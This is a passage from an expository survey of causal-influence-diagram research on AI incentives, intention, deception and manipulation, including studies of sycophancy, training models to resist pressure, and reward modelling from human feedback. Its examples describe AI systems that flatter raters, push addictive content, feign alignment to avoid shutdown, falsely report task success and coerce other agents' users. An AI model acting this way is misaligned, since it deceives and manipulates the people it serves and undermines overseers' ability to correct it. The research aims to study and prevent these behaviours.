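1. For each observation $W$, treat the decision and all the other observations as known. If they d-separate $W$ from every utility node that the decision can affect, $W$ is *nonrequisite*, which means that it cannot help the agent choose.
2. Delete the information links from all nonrequisite observations. The resulting graph is the *minimal reduction*.
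3. Look for a directed path from $X$ to $D$ in the minimal reduction. The original graph admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if there is one.

Step 1 also determines whether a graph admits positive value of information for $X$. One adds a link from $X$ to $D$ if there is none, then checks whether $X$ is requisite.

The test never wrongly rules out a response incentive. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to $D$, changing $X$ cannot change any of the requisite observations. Some optimal policy uses only those observations, so changing $X$ cannot change that policy's decision. A response incentive exists only if every optimal policy responds to $X$, so there is none in this case.

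The converse is harder to prove. If a path is open, an observation may help predict the utility, but that alone gives the agent no reason to act differently. If some raters are generous and add a point to whatever they read, an assistant that knows who they are can predict ratings better, but it has no reason to change its answers. For every graph that passes the test, Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct a model in which the observation changes the best decision. They point out that an attempted proof from 1999 had established only the statistical dependence.

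With several decisions, one round of deletions may not be enough, because deleting one link can make another nonrequisite. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) therefore repeats the deletions until no nonrequisite link remains. The order of the deletions does not affect the final graph.

### Responding to something the agent cannot see

An assistant rarely observes susceptibility directly. Suppose it sees the rater's messages, $M$, which are effusive or reserved, and the rater's account number, which is unrelated to anything else. Susceptibility affects how people write, so the graph contains $S \to M \to D$.

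The account number is nonrequisite, so we delete its link to the decision. The messages are requisite because they can carry information about the rating through susceptibility, along the path $M \leftarrow S \to H \to U$. We keep their link, so the directed path $S \to M \to D$ remains and the graph admits a response incentive on susceptibility, even though the assistant never sees that variable.

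For example, suppose half of raters are susceptible to flattery, 80% of susceptible raters write effusively, and 80% of the others write with reserve. Flattering an effusive writer has an expected rating of $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 5 = 8.2$, compared with 7 without flattery. Flattering a reserved writer has an expected rating of only 5.8. The optimal policy therefore flatters only effusive writers, for an average rating of 7.6. Making a rater susceptible would often change how they write, and therefore which answer they get.

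The standard example in this literature is about fairness: a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the hypothetical cohort of Everitt and colleagues, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and gender affects nothing relevant. The system therefore has no incentive to respond to gender, even though gender is one of its inputs. Every optimal predictor may respond to race through the school, although race is not an input. Race still has no value of information, because it adds nothing once the school is known.

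If the university hides the school from the system, the response incentive on race disappears, but race now has potential value of information. A system that inferred race from some other input could use it to perform better, and Everitt and colleagues warn that unexpected correlations can make this possible. A chatbot's developers don't even have the university's option, because the user's messages contain the question the chatbot has to answer and so can't be hidden from it.

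### Wanted and unwanted responses

We want AI systems to respond to some things about people. A system should shut down when asked, which Carey calls obedience and treats as a condition for safe shutdown. An assistant should also change its answer when a user points out a real mistake, and a recommender should take into account that a user dislikes horror films. But we don't want a chatbot to look for lonely users and exploit their loneliness, or to tell people that their mistaken beliefs are correct.

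A causal influence diagram can be the same whether fitting an answer to what a user thinks is helpful or dangerous. Suppose one user asks for a film and mentions hating horror, and another asks about a medicine and mentions believing that the dose is ten tablets. Avoiding horror films is good service, but going along with the mistaken dose could kill someone. If both users give higher ratings to answers that fit what they said, the two diagrams are identical. In each, the user's statement has an information link to the decision and an arrow to the rating, so both diagrams admit a response incentive.

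Adding the numbers does not distinguish flattery from good teaching either. If we replace "susceptible to flattery" in the example with "new to the subject", and flattery with a worked example, experts find the worked example tedious and rate it 5. Beginners understand the subject better after reading it and rate it 9. Everyone rates the standard answer 7. The graph, the functions and the optimal policy are the same as in the flattery example.

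The definition also doesn't specify how the decision changes. A system that disables the off switch as soon as it hears a request to stop counts as responding to the request, just as a system that stops does. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that graphical analysis can only distinguish responding from not responding, and they leave for further work the question of when a response is appropriate.

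The concept of a response incentive is useful, though, once somebody has decided that a response would be wrong. A policy is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute if changing that attribute for a given person would not change the probability of any decision about them. Everitt and colleagues prove that an attribute has a response incentive exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to it. If we treat susceptibility as the attribute, every optimal assistant in the example is unfair to susceptible raters, and training harder on the same objective will not remove the unfairness.

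### Targeted influence

Together, the two incentives describe targeted influence. The response incentive on susceptibility concerns *whom* the assistant flatters, and the instrumental control incentive on mood concerns what it gains by flattering them. An assistant that flatters everybody because most people like flattery has only the control incentive, while one that learns a person's fixed taste and caters to it has only the response incentive.

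Having both incentives is not quite enough, because they might be unrelated. An assistant could adapt its vocabulary to each user's expertise and, separately, flatter everyone. In the rated-answer example they are connected, because the assistant has reason to respond to a rater's susceptibility only because it can use the rater's mood. The only open path from the messages to the rating runs through that mood. If a charmed rater gave the same rating as a neutral one, we could delete the arrow $H \to U$. The messages would then become nonrequisite, and the response incentive on susceptibility would disappear along with the control incentive.

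In a real chatbot, the messages also contain the question, so their link would remain after the deletion, and the graph could no longer rule out a response to susceptibility. But the particular reason to exploit susceptibility would still be gone.

Williams and colleagues point out that targeting is also hard to notice. If only 2% of raters are susceptible, someone checking a few dozen conversations might well see only plain answers.

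### Training models to respond to evidence but not to pressure

Several groups published work in 2026 on a practical version of this problem. When a user disagrees with a language model, the disagreement may carry evidence, social pressure or both, and the model should respond only to the evidence.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) states this as two conditions. Let $Q$ be a question, $C$ and $C'$ two background texts that support opposite answers, and $P$ a message in which the user claims authority and asserts an opinion. A model is *pressure-independent* if its distribution of answers given $P$, $C$ and $Q$ is the same as without $P$. It is *evidence-responsive* if replacing $C$ with $C'$ changes that distribution. Both conditions are needed, because a model that ignores everything satisfies the first. *SWAY*, a measure of how far a user's confident phrasing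 shifts a model's answers, has the same weakness. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) acknowledges that a model that ignored all user input would do well on it.

Mohsin and colleagues built 800 groups of prompts that combine each of three levels of pressure with each of the two opposed texts. They then trained models with a reward that scores resistance to pressure and use of the text separately. The reward also has terms for taking a position, for not hedging or echoing the user, and for factual accuracy. The resistance term compares each answer with the model's own answer to the same text without pressure, so giving the same answer whatever the text says earns no extra reward. On an outside benchmark, the training reduced the models' tendency to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user by up to 17 percentage points, although it had not included that form of pressure.

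Their definition gives a claim of authority no weight. This is too strict in general, since a pharmacist's opinion about a dose is some evidence even without an argument. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, deal with this by stating how reliable the user is. Each of their puzzles has two possible answers and provides clues of known strength, so they can calculate exactly how confident a reasoner should be. A user then disagrees, which is evidence if the prompt describes the user as reliable, but not if it says the user is right only half the time.

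Under pure pressure, a model with 7 billion parameters abandoned its answer 77% of the time and one with 3 billion did so 91% of the time. Changes in style or in the user's prestige had no such effect. Yang and Yeung then compared remedies on the larger model:

| Method | Resists pressure | Updates on evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning to resist pressure only | 100% | 1% |
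| Copying internal activity from a run without pressure | 100% | 100% |
| A trained single-run approximation of the copying | 73% | 97% |

Fine-tuning produced a model that almost never changed its answer. The copying method runs the model a second time on a prompt with the pressure removed, and copies the activity of a few late layers into the original run. This is a nested counterfactual inside a network, because the model receives the real prompt but its internal state in those layers is what it would have been without the pressure. Somebody has to write the prompt without the pressure, so they must first decide which parts of the message are evidence. This is easy in the puzzles and harder when a single sentence contains both evidence and pressure.

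The conflict between the two aims also appears with ordinary questions. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested four open models on four datasets. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, the models gave up correct answers 17% to 74% of the time on average. Training one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, to resist such pressure on a fact-checking dataset reduced this rate by 33 points, but it also reduced the rate at which the model used evidence to correct its mistakes by about 50 points. On a dataset about obscure people and things, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding to pressure by 42 points and increased correction from evidence by about 10. Training for both aims together helped, though every model still failed to improve on both in at least one dataset.

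In a follow-up, *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) offer an explanation that fits the theory of response incentives well. They observe that the usual training data reward a model for resisting bare assertions and for accepting testimony that comes with reasons, whether or not the source is reliable. The model can see the source's reliability, but the observation is nonrequisite, so training gives the model no reason to respond to it. As Yang and Yeung put more weight on updating, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, while its rejection of worthless ones fell from 85% to 0%. The untrained model had accepted reliable sources 67% of the time and rejected worthless ones 52% of the time, so training removed some of its ability to tell the two apart.

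They then made the reward depend on reliability. In the new data, the model should change its answer only if the source's stated reliability exceeds the model's own prior confidence. If a source is right 75% of the time, for example, the model should change an answer it was 70% confident in but keep one it was 80% confident in. After training by preference comparisons, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 64% before.

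However, the model had learned to respond to the reliability that the source *claimed*. When an independent audit contradicted the claim, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the untrained model. A source can exploit the model by overstating its own record.

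## From incentive to intention, deception and manipulation

An instrumental control incentive is a property of a decision problem, and it has to hold under every optimal policy. Someone who accuses a chatbot of manipulation is claiming that this particular system changes what its users think, and does so on purpose. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that the possible notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, harm and covertness. So an incentive is at most part of what we need, and the obvious addition is intent.

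### What an agent intends

Researchers often avoid attributing intentions to AI systems because no agreed definition of intention applies to them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose one based on the reasons for an agent's choice. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed.

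In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended the payment. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would want to start the fire just as much, so he did not intend to destroy the car. The definition covers what lawyers call *direct* intent but not *indirect* intent, which includes almost certain side effects.

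Means to an end count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off. If any of these steps were certain to succeed without the robot's effort, it could skip that step. It therefore intends all of them, including staying switched on.

In the rated-answer example, the assistant flatters the rater and scores 9. A plain answer would score 7, or 11 if the rater were guaranteed to be charmed anyway. The assistant intended to charm the rater because this guarantee would make the plain answer at least as good as flattery. This test for intention removes the flattery but keeps the charm, unlike the test for an instrumental control incentive, which keeps the flattery and removes the charm.

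The simple definition fails when an agent has several reasons for an action. Suppose a donor gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and also ends up on a mailing list. Giving costs her 6 points and each of the three benefits is worth 4, so giving is worth 6 overall and keeping the money is worth 0. If she were guaranteed one benefit whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth 4 and she would still give, so no single benefit passes the test. If she were guaranteed two, keeping the money would be worth 8 and she would keep it. Ward and colleagues therefore count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that passes, provided that no smaller part of the set also passes. Each benefit belongs to such a pair, but the mailing list does not, because any set that passes with it would also pass without it.

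The definition of intention must also account for chance. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into a minefield, but sometimes a signal does not arrive and the submarine picks its direction at random. If it happens to pick the minefield, the spy gets what he wanted but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he did. The final definition therefore ties each intended outcome to particular settings of the unmodelled factors.

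In full, an agent with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes an outcome of $X$ in a setting $\varepsilon$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid W}}].$$

Here $\mathbf{Y}$ is a set of variables that includes $X$. For each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$, $W$ lists the settings in which its value is guaranteed, and the settings for $X$ include $\varepsilon$. The left-hand side is what the agent expects from its actual policy. The right-hand side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings listed in $W$, the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ still took the values that the actual policy gives them. Both $\mathbf{Y}$ and $W$ must be as small as possible.

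The model in these formulas represents the agent's beliefs about the world, which may be wrong. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house, planning to kill him. Louis is nervous, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because in his model the pedestrian and the uncle are different people.

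### A recommender with two optimal policies

Ward and colleagues also apply the definition to a recommender system that maximises watch time. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system knows each user's preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Users watch the genre they prefer, and they always watch addictive content. The system's utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise.

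Two policies are optimal, each with a utility of 1. The helpful one shows each user what they prefer, and the manipulative one shows everyone addictive content.

Under either policy, the system intends users to watch. Showing comedy to everyone instead would get 0.5 on average. If drama lovers were guaranteed to watch, that alternative would be just as good as the actual policy, so the system chooses its actual policy to get drama lovers to watch. Comparing the actual policy with showing drama to everyone gives the same result for comedy lovers.

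Whether we find intention here depends on which alternative policies we consider. The helpful policy already gets as much watch time as the manipulative one, so if it were the only alternative, no guarantee would be needed and we would find no intention.

We can distinguish the two policies by their intentions only if the diagram shows how addictive content works. Suppose we add a node for craving. Addictive content causes craving, and a user with a craving will watch anything. If users who prefer drama were guaranteed to have a craving, showing comedy to everyone would again be just as good as the manipulative policy. So the manipulative system intends to cause craving, while the helpful system neither causes it nor intends to.

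This example has no instrumental control incentive on craving, because the helpful policy is optimal and does not depend on it. An analyst who checked only for incentives would find nothing wrong, even if training had produced the manipulative system.

Some users may also fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The system does not intend this, since it happens under any policy. Ward and colleagues point out that an earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, gets this case backwards. Under that definition, an intended outcome must be the best possible one for the agent, so if a sleeping user is worth more to the system than any other, the system would intend only the watching it cannot influence. The newer definition requires an agent's decision to be an actual cause of whatever the agent intends, at least in the agent's own model.

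### How intention differs from an incentive

Incentive and intention have the same graphical criterion, so a developer who removes every path from the decision through a variable to the utility rules out both, whatever policy the agent follows.

If a path remains, an agent can have an incentive without an intention, or an intention without an incentive. The manipulative recommender has an intention without an incentive. The assistant that cannot tell which 2% of raters are susceptible to flattery has an instrumental control incentive on raters' mood, but its optimal policy is to answer everyone plainly. Guaranteeing that raters stay neutral would not make flattery more attractive, so the assistant does not intend to keep them neutral, and it has no other intention about their mood.

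An intention, unlike an incentive, has a direction because it concerns a specific outcome. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robotic surgeon that performs a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. If the patient dies, the surgeon's decision caused the death, but the surgeon did not intend it, because withholding surgery would still have been worse, even with death guaranteed. The surgeon intended the patient to survive, whereas an incentive on the variable for whether the patient lives would show only that the surgeon had reason to influence it.

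### Inferring intention from behaviour

It is hard to examine an AI system's own model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. They describe a system by a *policy oracle* $\Gamma$, a function that returns the policy the system would adopt after any given change to its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its policy:

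$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi \mid W}}),$$

again with $\mathbf{Y}$ and $W$ as small as possible. We do not need to know the system's goals to apply this test. However, it covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat stops heating if somebody else keeps the room warm, so it passes the test for intending a warm room.

The behavioural and subjective definitions agree if the system is *robustly optimal*, meaning it adopts an optimal policy after every possible change. It must also choose its original policy over the alternative only when this gives it strictly more utility. Otherwise, the recommender could keep showing addictive content after we guaranteed that users would watch, because it would lose nothing, and the test would fail to detect that it originally showed the content to get users to watch.

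Ward and colleagues first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's policy, so the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for going there. It could still have been part of the reason, because a complete test would also check every larger set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is not feasible. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, did change its route, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

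For language models, they added a sentence to a prompt to guarantee some outcome and looked for a change in the meaning of GPT-4's reply:

| Situation | Outcome that the new prompt guarantees | Change in the reply | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user suspects a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | From urging the user to call for help to recommending aspirin | Medical help was intended |
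| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stops hinting at bananas | "Banana" was intended |
| The same goal | The user says "apple" | None; it keeps hinting | "Apple" was not intended |
| The same goal, but the user will say "banana" only after "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | It moves on to "banana" | "Monkey" was intended as a means |
| A user wants a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive | The user already knows how to make C-4 | From translating to refusing | Teaching the user to make C-4 was intended |

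These are demonstrations rather than a statistical study, and the last one shows how the test can go wrong. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have realised the instructions were for an explosive until the new sentence mentioned C-4, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle, in which case it never intended to teach anyone to make one. Or it may have realised this from the start, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. The teaching may then have been intentional.

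An experimenter who adds a sentence to a prompt wants to change only one fact about the situation the prompt describes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models' beliefs depend heavily on context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. This makes it difficult to tell whether a new prompt has changed what the model believes, started a role-play or given the model a reason to mislead.

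The test can also miss influence that matters. To find out whether a flattering chatbot intends to charm its raters, we could tell it that the rater is already delighted. A robustly optimal assistant would switch to the plain answer and get 11 points instead of 9. But a chatbot trained into a habit of flattery might keep flattering, just as the first CoinRun agent kept running to the right. We would then conclude from the test that the chatbot doesn't intend to charm anyone, even though its flattery would charm raters just as much.

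### Incentives to deceive

In everyday use, deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) defines an incentive to deceive without referring to beliefs or intentions. It uses diagrams with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities, and analyses *Nash equilibria*, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

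Suppose an AI system knows a fact that a person does not. At an equilibrium, the system has an incentive to deceive the person about this fact if three conditions hold:

1. The person's decision would have been different if the system had followed some policy that was worse for itself.
2. The system would lose this influence if the person could observe the fact directly.
3. A person who could observe the fact would decide differently from how they actually decide.

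The second condition ensures that the influence works only through what the system reveals or hides. It also means that nobody can be deceived about something they observe.

In the main example, an AI system is aligned with human interests ($V = 1$) or not ($V = -1$), with equal probability. It knows which, and the human does not. The system chooses whether to help ($D^S = 1$) or not ($D^S = -1$). The human sees this choice and then leaves the system on ($D^T = 1$) or shuts it down ($D^T = -1$). The utilities are

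$$U^S = V D^S + 10\,D^T, \qquad U^T = V D^T.$$

An unaligned system gets $-1$ for helping and $1$ for not helping, plus $10$ if it stays on or $-10$ if it is shut down. If the human shuts down only systems that do not help, an unaligned system gets $-1 + 10 = 9$ for helping and $1 - 10 = -9$ for not helping. So every system helps, and the human never shuts one down.

All three conditions hold. If unaligned systems refused to help, the human would shut them down. If the human could see $V$, the system's behaviour would not affect the human's decision. The human would also then shut down unaligned systems, which they never do at the equilibrium. The human's expected utility is 0 at the equilibrium and would be 1 if they knew $V$. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if a system affects a person's utility only through that person's decisions, a truthful system is best for the person.

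The definition is deliberately broad. In another example, a system has to predict whether a diamond is still in a vault and is rewarded for giving precise coordinates that the human operator cannot interpret, so the operator has to guess. Under the definition, the system has an incentive to deceive the operator. Yet there is no path from the guess to the system's utility, so the system has neither an instrumental control incentive on the guess nor an intention to influence it. The definition also covers a third example, in which a system has not read an intelligence report but withholds it because a human who read it might launch a nuclear attack.

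Such a broad definition is useful for certifying that a system does not deceive in any way, but many philosophers would say that an unintended failure to inform is not deceit. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a narrower definition. A system deceives a person about a statement if it intentionally causes the person's decision, the person falsely believes the statement, and the system does not believe it. In a war game, for example, a player with weak forces defends a position as if the forces were strong, so that the opponent will not attack. Preventing the attack is intentional because the player would retreat when weak if the opponent were certain not to attack.

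The false booking reports that Williams and colleagues observed fit this narrower definition if the chatbot made them to get the thumbs-up. The user believed the booking had gone through, and the chatbot had received the error message. Flattery that only puts a rater in a good mood does not fit, because it need not involve a false belief.

### Manipulating other agents' humans

If several people have AI assistants that learn their goals from them, an assistant may have reason to influence the other people as well as the person whose feedback trains it. *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021) describes the relevant path, which runs from the manipulating assistant's decision through the other person's feedback and the other assistant's decision to the manipulator's reward. By changing what the other person says they want, the manipulator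 changes what that person's assistant does. For the manipulation incentive, the diagram must also have a path from the manipulator's decision to the victim's reward.

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives an example with two teams, each with a person and an assistant. During a pandemic, the people say which of two vaccines they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 doses of one type or 50 of each. A person's reward is $\theta N_1 + (1-\theta) N_2$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of doses of each type and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to the first type. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, in which case the best response for the person on the other team is to give in and provide no truthful feedback.

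The proposed remedy is a *shared value prior*, an assumption built into the assistants that different people want similar things. The two people's weights must differ by less than some small number, and 1/18 is small enough in this game. Fifty doses of each type are worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, while 90 doses of the first type are worth $90\,\theta$, which exceeds 50 only if $\theta$ is above 5/9. If the two people prefer different types, one weight is above 1/2 and the other below it. Since they differ by less than 1/18, both lie between 4/9 and 5/9, and both people are better off with 50 of each. The other person's honest answer is therefore evidence about what the assistant's own user wants, and a threat would destroy that evidence.

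Discussing *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022), an informal version of this work, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this solution is at best temporary, because once an assistant has learned what its user wants, it has nothing more to gain from other people's honest answers and can start manipulating them. Ward agreed that this is a problem and was not sure he endorsed the assumption, which may also be false. He suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, but said he had struggled to think of a more robust solution.

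He also proves a result that applies to anyone who learns from human feedback. If a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes, and does not care which person behaves in which way, then an observer can learn nothing from people's behaviour about what they want. This holds even if no manipulation happens, as long as the observer cannot tell whether it has.

### Does manipulation have to be covert?

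The assistant in the vaccine game makes its threat openly. Ward's 2022 definition of a manipulation incentive requires only that the influence leaves the target worse off, so it can cover open threats, which many philosophers would call coercion instead. In the most influential account of manipulation, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence. Researchers who use causal influence diagrams similarly define manipulation as *intentional and covert* influence. Under this definition, a system cannot manipulate a person it does not intend to influence.

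Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* reports the objection that the definition is too narrow, because clear cases of manipulation are often not covert. For example, someone may openly make a friend feel guilty to get a favour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, since more covert influence is on average more manipulative, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

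Another objection is that "covert" has no objective meaning. Recommender systems seem to influence people covertly when they appeal to users' biases and emotions. But almost any post appeals to somebody's biases or emotions, so whether an influence is covert seems to depend on personal opinion or social norms. If so, it is hard to see how a system could be trained to avoid covert influence.

Defenders of the definition reply that a system can influence users covertly without being trained to. Developers train recommenders to influence users by any means that work, and do not train them to avoid covert ones. If appealing to a bias is the easiest way to get a click, the system may well learn to do it. This explains why covert influence might occur, but critics can still ask what distinguishes it from other influence.

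The defenders answer that covert influence bypasses a person's rational deliberation. One critic proposed a more physical criterion, based on the membrane of a bacterium. A bacterium lets some things in through channels it controls, while other things pierce the membrane. Manipulation would then be influence that enters a person by bypassing the boundary they control. The defenders doubted that this helps much. Misleading and honest messages both enter through the eyes and ears, so we would have to define the boundary so that only the misleading ones bypass it, which is about as hard as defining rational deliberation.

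The same difficulty arises when we draw a diagram. We could split the human state into one node for considered judgment and another for mood, and count only influence through mood as covert. We could then use the graph to determine which influence is covert, but we would first have to decide which effects belong to which node.

### From optimal policies to trained models

We can infer from an incentive what optimal policies have in common, but trained models are rarely optimal. Training may stop too early or use too little data, the model may be too small, or training may settle on a policy that no small change improves. The first CoinRun agent, for example, learned to run to the right, although the goal in its training game was the coin. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits from the human writing it learned to imitate, even if nothing rewards them. We therefore have to test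 a trained model to find out what it does.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran such tests at Google DeepMind with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They separately measured how often the model uses manipulative techniques (*propensity*) and how far people change their beliefs and actions after talking to it (*efficacy*).

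Participants first gave their opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two groups then discussed the topic with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them towards one side. In one group, the model had instructions to use manipulative techniques. In the other, it had only the goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or make up information. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by donating part of their payment for the study to a campaign.

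Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, which is close to the defenders' account of covert influence. They measured it with a list of eight techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another language model checked each reply in the public-policy conversations for the techniques. The list makes it possible to count uses of these techniques, but an appeal to fear can also be an accurate warning.

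The model used at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. But the extra manipulation often did not make it significantly more persuasive. On public policy, both versions of the model were more persuasive than the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, both again outperformed the cards on three measures, and the manipulative instructions gave a significant advantage on only one of them, strengthening beliefs that people already held. On supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

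People who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs in the model's favour, while those who encountered attacks on an out-group or attempts to make them doubt their environment were more likely to. These are correlations within conversations, so they do not show that the techniques caused the difference. The measure of efficacy also includes people whom the model persuaded with good arguments.

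Both versions of the model got their goal from a prompt, so the experiment measures how a model behaves when it has a reason to change someone's mind, not whether training on human feedback would give it that reason. To test for intention, one could tell the model that the participant already agrees and see whether it stops using the techniques.

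## The human-feedback training loop as a diagram

Training on human feedback can give a system an incentive to change people's minds, depending on how developers set up the training. A person may rate every output, or a reward model may do the scoring, and developers may or may not refit that model during training. A person's state of mind lies on a path from the system's decision to its reward in only some of these setups.

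### When a person rates the output

The rated-answer example is already a diagram of direct rating, with a path through the rater's mood, $D \to H \to U$. The arrow from $D$ to $H$ is hard to remove because people have to see an answer before they can rate it, and seeing it can change their mood or beliefs. The arrow is there even if the assistant answers the rater only once.

The arrow from $H$ to $U$ represents the claim that a person in a different state would rate the same output differently. Experimenters can test this by changing the raters while keeping the outputs the same, and two groups did so in 2025.

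In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car and asked which video in each pair they preferred. One showed fast driving that left little room for error, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. Beforehand, some participants watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched nothing.

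The study collected data from 259 people and, after attention checks, analysed 46 in each group. The analysis used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the crash was more cautious was 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing.

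Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found larger effects. Their participants learned how a simple grid game awards points and then compared routes that a vehicle took through it. One can judge a route by the points earned so far, or by the quality of the decisions, which also takes into account the points still within reach. The researchers tried to move people towards one of these rules and measured how often their choices agreed with it:

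| Intervention | Rule | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant number beside each route | Points so far | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the relevant number beside each route | Quality of decisions | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training people to use the rule | Points so far | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training people to use the rule | Quality of decisions | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training people in one game, testing them in another | Points so far | 60.0% | 86.3% |
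| Training people in one game, testing them in another | Quality of decisions | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | Points so far | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording the question | Quality of decisions | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The two small decreases are not statistically significant. In the experiment that displayed the number, each group had about 40 people, and nobody told them to use the number. The other groups had only 9 or 10 people each. The training experiment also changed the final question, asking people trained on points which route had the highest score so far, so part of its effect may come from people answering a different question. The rewording experiment changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which raised agreement with the points rule by about 10 percentage points. In a version of the game with random events,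 rewording produced no significant shift towards the intended rule.

People's choices changed more than their opinions. People trained to judge by points followed that rule in about three-quarters of their choices, but rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 on a seven-point scale. The human state in the diagram must therefore include how a person understands the question, as well as their mood and beliefs.

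In both studies, the researchers influenced the participants. The results support the arrow from the human state to the feedback, but they provide little evidence about how much an answer can influence the person rating it. The car videos come closest to testing this, because the system's earlier behaviour changed how people judged its later behaviour.

### When a frozen reward model does the scoring

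Developers often fit a reward model to a batch of ratings, freeze it, and train the policy on its scores. Let $D_0$, $H_0$ and $F_0$ be the earlier answers, the moods of the people who read them, and the ratings they gave. Let $\theta$ be the fitted reward model. The diagram is then

$$D_0 \to H_0 \to F_0 \to \theta \to U \leftarrow D,$$

with a further arrow from $D_0$ to $F_0$ for the quality of the earlier answers. The raters finished their work before the assistant chose its new answer $D$. No path runs from $D$ through anybody's state of mind to the score, so the assistant cannot have an instrumental control incentive on any person.

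A reward model fitted to the rated-answer example gives the flattering answer 9 and the plain answer 7, so the policy that maximises this score still flatters. The flattering answer's score includes the 4 points that charm added to the ratings. The assistant may also charm later users, but only as a side effect.

Freezing the reward model removes one danger, which is that the assistant can gain by finding a new way to charm live raters. A new way of charming people then earns nothing extra unless the frozen model happens to overrate it.

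The policy can also still target susceptible raters after the freeze. If raters' messages contain clues about who is susceptible, a reward model that takes the messages as input will learn which raters reward flattery. The optimal policy then flatters only those raters, so the response incentive on susceptibility remains although the control incentive on mood is gone.

Training can also make flattery much more common than it was. Developers usually penalise a policy for moving away from the model they started with. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

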